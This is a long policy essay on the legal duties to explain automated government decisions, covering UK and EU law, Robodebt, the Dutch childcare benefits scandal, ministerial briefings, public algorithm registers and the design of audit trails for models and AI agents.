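The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. An organisation in the EU needs one of the three exceptions before it can take a significant decision by solely automated means, but one in the UK usually does not. The main restriction, in Article 22B, applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For those, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision.

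In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision of this kind. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. "Information" is vaguer than the CJEU's "procedure and principles actually applied". The UK right of access still covers the logic involved, but UK courts don't have to follow CJEU judgments made after 2020, so a British claimant could not rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* alone to challenge the letter with the formula. Her best argument would be that nobody can make useful representations about a decision without knowing which facts it was based on.

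The safeguards are weaker in policing. The same Act lets a police force leave them out where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, provided that a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whether involvement is meaningful depends on how the work is organised, but a minister can also settle the question for particular kinds of decision through regulations that Parliament approves. The claimant's rights could therefore change even if the agency treats her the same way.

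### Decisions that a person and a system make together

The EU and UK rules have the same gap. The strictest duties do not apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, however much the system shaped the result.

The invented agency's original arrangement, in which the model only flags claims for an officer, falls into this gap. An officer who asks for bank statements and then reduces the payment has really decided the case, but knowing the score may make the officer quicker to read an unclear bank transfer as hidden income. The claimant can still obtain the data about her, including the score, but neither set of rules clearly entitles her to learn how it was calculated. She could point out that Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least" for solely automated decisions, which suggests that it might be due in other cases. The CJEU has not extended the requirement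 to such cases in either credit ruling.

The SCHUFA judgment closes only part of the gap. If the agency's officers reduce or stop payments after 60 per cent of flags, that is too few to say they follow the model in almost all cases, but the model has still determined which claimants risk losing money.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, includes a right that covers such shared decisions. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, applies when an organisation has taken a decision about a person "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The wording does not include "solely", so the right still applies when an officer is involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

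The affected person's claim is against the *deployer*, the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. The deployer must clearly explain the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

The right covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about essential public benefits. It does not cover one listed use, systems that help run critical infrastructure such as power supplies. The invented agency might also argue that a model which only picks files for checking falls outside the wording on benefits. EU and national law can make further exceptions. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, takes this to mean that Article 86 does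 not apply whenever the GDPR explanation is available. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that the new right will have limited practical effect, for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

BEUC argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* test also applies to Article 86, because both rights require something "meaningful" and both exist so that people can use their other rights. This is persuasive about clarity and purpose, but it is less certain how much detail Article 86 requires, since "the role of the AI system" is not the same as "the logic involved". The invented agency could write "a model selected your file for review" and claim to have described the role, but the claimant would still not know why the model selected her. The agency's own requirements should therefore cover both the system's role and the logic involved.

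### Whether Article 86 already applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect. It amended the Act to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices.

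The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it does not affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The amended list of dates, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, contains no exception for Article 86, so people have formally had this right since the general date of 2 August 2026.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk has been postponed. An agency could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that an agency doesn't need technical standards to explain a decision.

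The transitional rule for older systems may be a bigger obstacle for her. Under the new Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules start only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this limit also covers the right in Article 86, which would currently apply to almost nothing because every system in use today counts as an older one. A court might read the rule more narrowly, because its recital is about selling and certifying products. Either way, organisations that provide or use high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

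EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from a network of digital rights groups and its partners, criticises the delay for giving companies a reason to launch systems before December 2027 to avoid the high-risk duties. For the claimant at the invented agency, the worst case is a wait until August 2030. An agency choosing its requirements now should write them as if Article 86 already applied to it, because it may turn out to apply, and a system bought this year could well still be running in 2030.

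The GDPR may change too. The Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. These were still under negotiation when the amendments to the AI Act became law, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

### The duty to give reasons

Administrative law also commonly requires public bodies to give reasons for a decision that goes against someone, although the details vary by country and type of decision. Unlike Article 86, this older duty applies today and doesn't depend on what technology the agency used or how anyone classified it. It serves a similar purpose, though. BEUC cites another CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court held that a person should know enough to decide whether going to court is worthwhile.

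But an agency can fulfil the duty without mentioning the model. For example, an officer could write, "Your bank statements show 900 euros of undeclared income in May, and the regulations require us to recover the overpayment." This gives complete reasons for the decision and lets the claimant dispute the 900 euros. It doesn't help her if she suspects that the agency keeps checking people like her and leaves others alone. The duty also doesn't generally bind banks, landlords or private employers, although some countries have separate rules for particular sectors, such as the US requirement that lenders send a notice when they refuse credit.

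The table shows how all four sets of rules would apply to the invented agency, first if it were in the EU and then, for Article 22C, if it were in the UK.

| How the agency reduces or stops the payment | GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | UK Article 22C | AI Act Article 86 | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model acts alone | Applies | Applies | Adds only what the GDPR does not already provide | Usually applies |
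| An officer signs, but almost always follows the model | Probably applies, by analogy with SCHUFA | Applies if the officer's part is not meaningful | As above, if the GDPR applies | Usually applies |
| An officer weighs the evidence and decides | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if the system is high-risk and the transitional rules allow it | Usually applies, but the reasons may leave out the model |

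In the last row, Article 86 and the duty to give reasons each cover what the other leaves out. The agency can meet both requirements by adding one paragraph to the officer's letter: "A computer system selected your claim for checking because you had reported two changes late and your income figures did not match. I then examined your bank statements and made the decision myself." This takes little extra work and removes the incentive to add an officer just to avoid explaining the model.

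### Whether the explanations will be hollow

Sceptics expect rights like these to produce paperwork. The organisation writes the explanation itself and knows that hardly anyone can check it, so the easiest way to comply is a standard paragraph approved by its lawyers. CK's case is good evidence for their view. She won a final ruling in October 2019, and more than five years later the CJEU was still explaining what the company had to tell her. Few people would persist that long over a contract worth 10 euros a month. Even BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, warns that without clear guidelines the article could become "a purely formal obligation".

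Defenders of the right reply that an explanation should be judged by whether the person can use it to contest the result. The CJEU reasoned this way in *Dun & Bradstreet*. BEUC also quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what a person needs to see depends on her other rights. For example, someone with a right to correct errors must be able to see them. By this test, the letter with the formula fails even though every number in it is right. A standard paragraph also fails, because it contains no fact that the claimant could dispute.

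BEUC would go further and require deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to promptly say why if they think they owe no explanation. It also wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the AI Act, such as poor data or a lack of effective human oversight, so that people can complain to the authority that enforces the Act. The first two proposals would help people like CK. The third is too much to expect of a letter, because a claimant can't judge from it whether the agency tested its model properly, and an auditor should judge that instead.

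The defenders are right about how to write an explanation, but their test doesn't make an unwilling company provide one. Regulators and courts must do that, and act faster than they did for CK. The test also works less well when the information about a claimant is all correct. If she did report two changes late and her income figures do differ, she has nothing in the second letter to correct. She can still dispute the justification for the rule, so the letter should tell her where to find the published system account.

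## What ministers and the public need to know about a system

The claimant's letter refers her to a published system account. Ministers and the public need that account more than she does, because they are rarely concerned with a single claimant's case. A minister has to decide whether the agency may use its model at all, and the public has to judge that choice. Knowing that one claimant reported two changes late doesn't help with either task.

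Some individual cases reach a minister. In England, ministers decide certain planning appeals, and they need the same case explanation and audit trail as any other decision-maker. More often a tribunal hears the appeal, and the minister needs to know about it only if the agency lost because its rule was wrong, rather than because of an error in one person's record, such as a wrong date of birth. A death linked to a decision also calls for a case explanation, and for a search for other people the same fault might have harmed. Members of parliament also raise constituents' cases. A minister often can't discuss a constituent's file in public, but should know what is in it before telling parliament that the system works well.

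### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover supposed benefit overpayments. It took more than 750 million Australian dollars from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

The technology was simple. A computer compared the income a person had declared with the income her employer had reported to the tax office, and the department told her to explain any difference online. If she didn't, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be a whole year. Suppose a woman earned 1,200 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reported 15,600 dollars for the year, an average of 600 dollars over 26 fortnights. The system would count 600 dollars of income in every fortnight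 she was out of work, and the department could demand some of her benefits back. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

Officials knew about this problem before the scheme started, according to the overview of a royal commission's investigation, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a minute to two ministers, Scott Morrison and Marise Payne, said the plan would need new legislation. Morrison signed the minute on 20 February. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no legislation was needed. The draft didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of calculating payments would not change.

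Cabinet approved the scheme, which was to examine 866,857 possible overpayments. Staff had been reviewing about 20,000 files a year by hand. Trials in 2015 showed that only about 40 per cent of people made contact after receiving a letter, so the department could have expected the system to average the income of most of those who did not. The department launched the full online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the trials. Staff had left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

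Several ministers could have discovered the legal problem by asking. InQld's *Robodebt concerns ‘dismissed or ignored’ by Coalition ministers, Commission finds* (2023) reports the commission's finding that if Christian Porter had asked his department for legal advice in early 2017, the department would probably have found the scheme unlawful and ended it. Alan Tudge, another minister responsible for the scheme, told the commission that he never thought to ask whether it was legal. He considered that a matter for the Attorney-General or senior officials (The New Daily, 2023). A third minister, Stuart Robert, publicly defended the debts with statistics that the commission found he knew could not be right. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, read out a finding that one minister knew two families saw the scheme as a factor in a relative's suicide. That minister still did not order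 a full review.

A court declared the scheme illegal in 2019, and The New Daily puts the compensation that followed at 1.8 billion dollars. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that in 2015 Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that Withnell knew of the 2014 advice. The anti-corruption commission referred neither of them for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

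The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The royal commission said he had allowed Cabinet to be misled. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt conduct by him and, according to Canberra Daily, attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, said this cleared him. The anti-corruption commission had the narrower job of deciding whether anyone's conduct was corrupt under a particular statute. On either account, the official position on legislation reversed within eleven days, and the proposal to Cabinet did not explain why.

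### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. For years it demanded the whole benefit back over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and some owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk model scored applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff did not know why the model had given those applications high scores.

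The model helped determine who would face the all-or-nothing rule, although it did not create the rule. A minister who asked only how accurately the model predicted mistakes could have been reassured by the answer without learning what happened to the people who made them.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax administration, wrote in a memo that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. That August the national ombudsman also criticised its treatment of the group. Parliament did not see Palmen's memo until late 2020. That December a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed officials, ministers, the administrative courts and Parliament, and criticised the finance ministry for keeping ministers and Parliament badly informed.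 The government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority had already found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros.

An Australian minister could have uncovered the problem by asking for one piece of legal advice. A Dutch minister who asked a general question would have depended for an answer on the administration that had left Palmen's memo unanswered. Besides what the team running the system chooses to report, a briefing therefore needs the number of complaints, the appeals the agency lost and any legal advice against the plan, preferably supplied by people outside that team.

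### What a briefing must answer

A minister should get written answers to five questions before approving a system, and updated answers every year while it runs. What is the legal power for using it? What policy choices do its thresholds contain? How often is it wrong, and for whom? Who can stop it? What does the agency not know? The invented benefit agency, whose model flags claims for an officer, could answer them as follows.

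The answer about legal power should name the provision and say what it does not allow. For example, the agency might write that the law lets officers examine any claim, so a model may choose which ones they examine, but does not let a model suspend a payment. In Australia, OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new laws, says that a system needs express authority if it makes an administrative decision under legislation itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it can lawfully go ahead without new legislation, include any legal advice on that point, and state whether the government's own solicitor agreed with the advice. To deal with warnings that stay in draft, it recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they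 decided not to. A minister's briefing should list any drafts still outstanding.

The threshold determines how many people the agency checks whose claims are correct. Suppose that at 0.40 the model flags 5,500 of the 40,000 claims and officers find errors in 3,025 of them. At 0.60 it would flag 2,400 and they would find errors in 1,680. The lower threshold catches 1,345 more errors, but officers also check 1,755 more people whose claims were correct. A data scientist can calculate these numbers, but whether the extra checks are worthwhile is a political choice, and the minister should make it knowingly.

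Error rates need to be broken down by group, and a single rate for each group can mislead. The agency might report these figures:

| | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with no error | 27,000 | 7,500 |
| Flagged claims | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| Flagged claims with an error | 1,650 (55% of flags) | 1,375 (55% of flags) |
| Flagged claims with no error | 1,350 (5% of correct claims) | 1,125 (15% of correct claims) |

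Flags are right equally often for both groups, but among people with correct claims, those born abroad are three times as likely to face a check. An official could reassure the minister by truthfully reporting only the first fact. The gap arises because errors are more common among claimants born abroad in this example, perhaps because the form exists in only one language. The model also finds the same share of errors in both groups, 55 per cent. As long as errors are more common in one group, no adjustment can keep both the accuracy of flags and the share of errors found equal across groups and also give people with correct claims the same chance of a check, unless the model makes no false flags. The briefing should show how often flags are right and how often people with correct claims are checked in each group, and let the minister decide whether to accept the difference, change the model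 or rewrite the form.

The briefing should include the name of the person who can stop the system, how quickly that person can act, and what happens to claims in the meantime. Kate Chaney, an independent member of the Australian Parliament, is campaigning for a law on automated decisions. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she says that an algorithm decided older people's care funding for most of a year and no one could override its mistakes. By her account, after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed staff to correct results, but only those that were "clearly incorrect".

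The section on what the agency doesn't know will be the hardest to get officials to write. The invented agency knows what officers found in the 5,500 flagged claims, but it can estimate the number of errors in the other 34,500 only by checking a random sample. If it hasn't done so, it can't fill in the second and last rows of the table, and the briefing should say that. It may also not know how many people gave up a valid claim after being asked for documents. Robodebt's trials left a similar gap, since nobody had established why most people didn't respond.

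The annual briefing should compare these answers with what happened and list any changes to the model, lost appeals and deaths that relatives have linked to it. An approval that expires unless the minister renews it would be safer than one that lasts until somebody objects. The full briefing should be for systems that can leave people worse off, with a one-page list for the rest, because a department may have hundreds of systems and a minister who receives hundreds of briefings might not read any of them. Tudge's view that lawyers should deal with legality is partly reasonable, because a minister can't research every point of law. Under this arrangement the lawyers still do the research, but the minister receives their answer even without asking for it.

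### When English law requires a minister to ask

In English law, a decision can be unlawful if the person making it failed to ask for relevant information. The leading case concerns Tameside, a council near Manchester that had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to choose their pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the earlier plan.

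The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against him in a judgment reported in 1977. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. Lawyers call the obligation to take those steps the *Tameside* duty, or duty to inquire.

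In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that the duty applies when AI materially influences an official's decision. The official should then inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and do so more thoroughly when the decision relies more heavily on the system. The duty would therefore cover decisions that the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions do not. Browne Jacobson, a law firm that advises public bodies, sees a similar risk for an authority that can't explain where its key data came from or how good the data are.

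The courts have kept the duty narrow. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to find out. A judge will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, and if the missing information is so central that the decision is irrational without it. It isn't enough that another inquiry would have been sensible. A 2019 Court of Appeal ruling gives claimants more help. The Home Office had refused migrants permission to stay because their income figures differed from their tax records, a mismatch much like the one in the invented agency's formula. The court confirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

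Paul Craig, who wrote a standard textbook on administrative law, doubts that this test is strict enough. He argues for a more demanding duty when AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review by the courts when AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq replies that the existing test is sufficient, because a system's reliability becomes central once an authority relies heavily on the system.

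Huq's answer is easier for a court to adopt, since it needs no new test, but it leaves a lot to the judge. An agency that had read only the supplier's brochure could say that it had made some inquiry and that the rest was a matter for its own judgment. The argument is also stronger against the approval of a system than against a single decision made with it. The model's error rate is central to the minister's decision to let the model choose whom to check, but hardly central to the decision of an officer at the invented agency who reduces a payment because of what the bank statements show. Under Huq's argument, a minister who approved the model without asking about its error rates would be in the same position as the education secretary, and a proper briefing would be evidence that the minister had asked.

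Equality law can require more. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by never trying to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether this duty and the *Tameside* duty also apply when a public body fails to collect data on how its processes work. If they do, a department may not be able to defend itself by saying it has no figures broken down by age, sex or race.

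### Australia's unfinished law

In July 2023, the Robodebt commission recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automation in government services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review of a decision, departments would explain their systems in plain language on their websites, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

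Progress has been slow. Public consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government moved to regulate automated decisions in July 2026, with the Attorney-General in charge of the work. Rather than wait, Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require the government to be open about where it uses automated decisions, allow human override of high-risk ones and provide a right to quick review. It would also create a public register and give the Ombudsman audit powers, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). In late November the bill was still before Parliament, with no recorded progress since its second reading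 opened on 7 September. Bills from individual members seldom pass in Australia without government support.

A narrower duty starts sooner, on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act must then say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that human review of the output does not exempt a decision. This avoids the gap in European and British law for decisions that people and systems make together. But people who read such a statement learn only that these decisions happen. Neely also describes national AI standards that the government plans to legislate in early 2027. The first proposals concern data centres and the training of the most advanced models, so they would not have stopped Robodebt.

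### What public registers contain

People can't ask about a system they have never heard of. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. Several governments publish registers or statements to address this, but they differ in what one entry covers and who must publish it.

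Each record under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard includes how a tool contributes to decisions, what people do with its output, its technical details and its risks. In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister said that the standard had been compulsory for departments and arm's-length bodies since February 2024 and that "over 36" records had been published. The UK has 24 ministerial departments and hundreds of other public bodies, so it seems much more likely that most tools have no published record than that very few of these bodies use them.

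The Dutch Algorithm Register collects similar information, including the legal basis and the role of staff. Registration was still voluntary in 2024, when the Netherlands Court of Audit found that few of the surveyed AI systems were in the register.

Canada's published impact assessments are unusually detailed, but they cover only administrative decisions. A separate register of federal AI systems opened in November 2025 with 409 entries. It covers a wider range of systems in less detail, and most of them are internal tools.

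Australian federal agencies must each publish an AI transparency statement. It explains why the agency uses AI, the kinds of use, and how the agency monitors them. The statement covers the agency as a whole and doesn't have to list individual systems.

| | One entry covers | Compulsory? | Latest count here |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK recording standard | One tool | Yes, for central government | Over 36 (November 2025) |
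| Dutch register | One algorithm | No, as of 2024 | About 22 of 433 surveyed AI systems (2024) |
| Canadian AI register | One system | Yes, for federal departments | 409 (November 2025) |
| Australian statements | A whole agency | Yes, for most federal agencies | Systems not counted |

These numbers can't be used to rank the countries, because Canada's 409 entries include minor office tools that the UK standard would leave out, and only the Dutch figure comes from comparing the register with a separate count of what exists. Without such a count, readers can't tell whether a register with 400 entries is nearly complete or missing thousands. A government that wants people to trust its register should have an auditor estimate how much is missing.

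A claimant can learn from a good entry that a model exists, who is responsible for it and what it is supposed to do, which is enough to ask a precise question. Journalists and researchers can compare entries and notice, for instance, that two agencies buy the same product and describe its risks differently. But the claimant can't learn from an entry why the model flagged her claim. An entry also describes the procedure on paper, so it may include an officer's review of every flag even if officers have only two minutes for each. Unless the rules require error rates, most agencies will leave them out.

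An entry for Robodebt could have accurately described the system as comparing declared income with tax data and inviting people to explain any difference, without revealing that it averaged income. If the department had published its actual rules, as the royal commission later recommended, a welfare lawyer could have seen at once that the system divided income across fortnights. Publication still might not have been enough, because openness helps only if someone with the power to stop a system has to respond to what outsiders find. Critics had worked out the averaging and were attacking it publicly by early 2017, but the scheme ran until 2019.

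### The case for secrecy

Agencies have good reasons not to publish everything about a system, most commonly that people will game it. How serious this is depends on what people would have to do to game it. A claimant who learns that late reports raise her score can lower it by reporting on time, which is what the invented agency wants. If she learns that changes of address count against her, she may stop reporting them, and the agency loses information it needs. The agency could publish the list of factors but keep the exact weights and threshold secret. It could also select some claims at random, since nobody can learn how to avoid a random check. The French family-benefit fund went further and published its model's code, which suggests that agencies sometimes overestimate the danger.

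Security is a stronger reason for secrecy when a system looks for organised crime or attacks on a network. A criminal who knows which pattern of payments triggers an alert can use another. Australia's transparency policy excludes its defence and intelligence agencies entirely. That exclusion is too broad a model for other agencies, because they can tell the public that a system exists and what legal power it operates under without revealing what triggers an alert. A security-cleared auditor or parliamentary committee can examine the rest.

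Trade secrets are the weakest of the three reasons when the customer is a government, because the public body chose the supplier and could have set conditions before signing. Suppliers do have a real interest in keeping competitors from copying their products, and the UK standard allows exemptions for commercially sensitive information. In the South Wales case, the manufacturer had refused to reveal details of the data behind its facial recognition software. The court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own duty to check for bias. An agency can also publish test results, such as error rates by group, without disclosing how the product works.

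The Robodebt commission said that calling something a Cabinet document should no longer be enough to keep it confidential, and that the government should have to identify a public interest that justified withholding it. An agency could usefully apply the same test to each part of a register entry that it wants to withhold. The entry should then state what kind of information is missing, the ground for withholding it, and which outside body has seen it.

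## What the record of a decision must contain

The audit trail should record the details of each claimant's case that the register entry leaves out. An agency needs to design the trail before the system goes live, because nobody can later recover a screen that the software didn't save or a tax figure that it overwrote.

### A complete entry

The table lists the fields of a good audit trail, the question each field answers, and the entry for the invented agency's claimant. It is based on the original arrangement, in which an officer decides.

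| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and time | Which decision is this, and when did it happen? | Claim 20417. Scored 1 September, 06:12. Decided 2 September, 10:47. |
| Input: changes of circumstances | What did the system know, from where, and as of when? | New job 3 March, reported 28 April. New rent 1 June, reported 20 July. Agency's own register, read 1 September. |
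| Input: declared income | As above | 1,150 euros for May. Claimant's form, received 7 June. |
| Input: income in tax records | As above | 1,310 euros, no month given. Tax office file created 20 May, loaded 21 May. |
| Input: address | As above | No changes. Population register, read 1 September. |
| Data transformations | How did these facts become the model's numbers? | Reports more than 30 days after a change count as late: 2. On 7 June the system compared declared income with the newest tax figure on file. The difference was over 50 euros, so income mismatch: 1. Address changes: 0. |
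| Versions | Which model, prompt, rules and threshold applied? | Model 3.2. Comparison rule 1.4. Threshold 0.40, approved by the minister on 14 January. No prompt, because the system uses no language model. |
| Raw output and confidence | What did the system produce? | z = 0.2, probability 0.55, flagged. No separate measure of confidence. |
| What the officer was shown | What could the officer have noticed? | "Risk: high (0.55). Late reports: 2. Income mismatch: yes." |
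| What the officer did and why | Who decided, and on what grounds? | Officer 118 opened the claim at 10:41 and suspended payment at 10:47. Reason: "Late reports, and income does not match tax data. Payslips needed." |
| Notice sent | What did the agency tell her? | Letter posted 2 September. Exact copy stored. |
| Later corrections | What did the agency find out afterwards? | 15 September: officer 204 changed income mismatch to 0 after seeing her payslips. New probability 0.35. Payment restarted, with arrears. |

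The income mismatch was false. The date of the tax file shows that the system had compared her pay for two different months. Employers report each month's pay after the month has ended, so a file created on 20 May could not include her pay for May. The 1,310 euros was her pay for April, which included 160 euros of holiday pay. The tax office's next file, from June, gives 1,150 euros for May, as she had declared. Without the mismatch, the system would not have flagged her.

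A log containing only her three numbers, the model version, the score and the officer's name would not have revealed the mistake. The fuller entry also helps the agency trace the mistake to a comparison rule that never checked that the two months matched, and to an officer's screen that left out the amounts and the date of the file. The agency can now search for every other form it compared with the 20 May file and correct those cases without waiting for claimants to complain.

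For each input, the record needs to give the period it describes and the day the agency obtained it. The tax figure had only the day it was obtained, which was enough because the agency knew when employers report. A correction should be a new line that leaves the old one in place. If officer 204 had replaced the 1 with a 0, the record would show a claimant with a probability of 0.35 whose payment had stopped, with no reason given.

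Software logs usually record what the software did but not what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are insufficient when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes also recording when authority passed from one party to another, when a person checked the work, how anyone corrected a mistake and who was responsible for the final decision. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisation chart doesn't cover this, although some organisations think it does. The commentary calls for the reviewer's name and authority, and what triggers an intervention.

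If the claimant's entry records only "model 3.2", another log must describe what model 3.2 was. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes such a log for the whole life of a system. It covers the training data, tests, releases and changes of settings, together with the human decisions about them: approvals, statements that a requirement has been met, and waivers. In one of the paper's examples, an imaginary bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version was in use that day, which instructions it had and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across emails and several technical tools.

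### Replay and what defeats it

To replay the claimant's case, the investigator loads model 3.2, enters 2, 1 and 0, and gets 0.55 again. This rules out several explanations, such as a corrupted program or an edited score, but the replay repeats the false mismatch. Replay is more useful when the investigator changes one input. Running the case again with the mismatch set to 0 shows that the error changed the outcome.

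Even this simple replay can fail. If the agency adjusts a weight but keeps the label "3.2", the result may no longer be 0.55, and nobody will know whether the original score was wrong or the model has changed. The agency must therefore give every change a new version number and keep the old version in a form that still runs. It should also store the tax figure itself in the record. If the record contains only a link to the tax database, and the tax office replaces the figures each month, a replay in September will use different numbers from those the system used in June.

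Language models are harder to replay because most systems pick tokens partly at random. An engineer can make the software always pick the most probable token, or fix the seed, which is the number that starts the random sequence. Either step makes the same text more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the system picks, and everything after it may then change too.

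Many agencies will also rent a language model that runs on the supplier's computers. Suppliers withdraw old versions, often within a year or two of release, and the agency then can't run the model again because it never had a copy. Inquiries often take longer than that. The royal commission on Robodebt reported in 2023 on decisions officials made in 2015.

When exact replay is impossible, the agency should keep enough evidence to examine what happened without it:

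- the complete instructions and file given to the model, and its complete output, word for word
- the supplier's exact version name, the settings, and the seed if there was one
- a note of why nobody can repeat the run, and from what date
- for serious decisions, the results of several runs made at the time
- the old and new versions' answers to a fixed set of test cases, collected before the old version disappears

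The repeated runs show how far a result depended on chance. Suppose a language model reads the claimant's bank statements 20 times and reports undeclared income in 11 of those runs. An officer who saw only one of those 11 reports would not know that the finding was unstable. If all 20 runs agree, the result probably didn't depend on chance, but it may still be wrong, since the model may misread the same transfer every time. Extra runs cost money, so they make sense for a decision to stop someone's income but not for sorting the post.

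### When an agent works in many steps

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses which tools to use. Suppose the invented agency uses one to prepare flagged claims for its officers. The agent looks up the benefit rules, queries the tax database, has a second agent summarise the bank statements and drafts a letter. If the second agent records a loan from the claimant's sister as wages, the first agent repeats the error in the letter. A record of the letter alone won't show that the error began in the summary.

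Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder that stores eight things about every step:

- the action the agent proposed
- the automatic checks that examined it, and their verdicts
- the person who approved it, and what that person saw
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used
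- the versions of the software involved
- which agent had asked for the step, and how much authority it had passed on

The record keeps the proposed action separate from the command that ran because software between the agent and the database can alter the request. For documents, the recorder stores a *hash*, a short code computed from the text. The agency can use the hash to check that a document is the one the agent read, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the agent consulted a web page of guidance that the ministry later rewrote, the agency also needs a dated copy. The last item on the list, which covers hand-overs, would show that the first agent had asked the second only to summarise the statements, so the second agent would have exceeded its authority if it changed a payment.

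The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it. This is a sensible general rule, but if the officer read the reasoning before deciding, the agency should keep it as part of what the officer was shown, whether or not the stated reasons are true.

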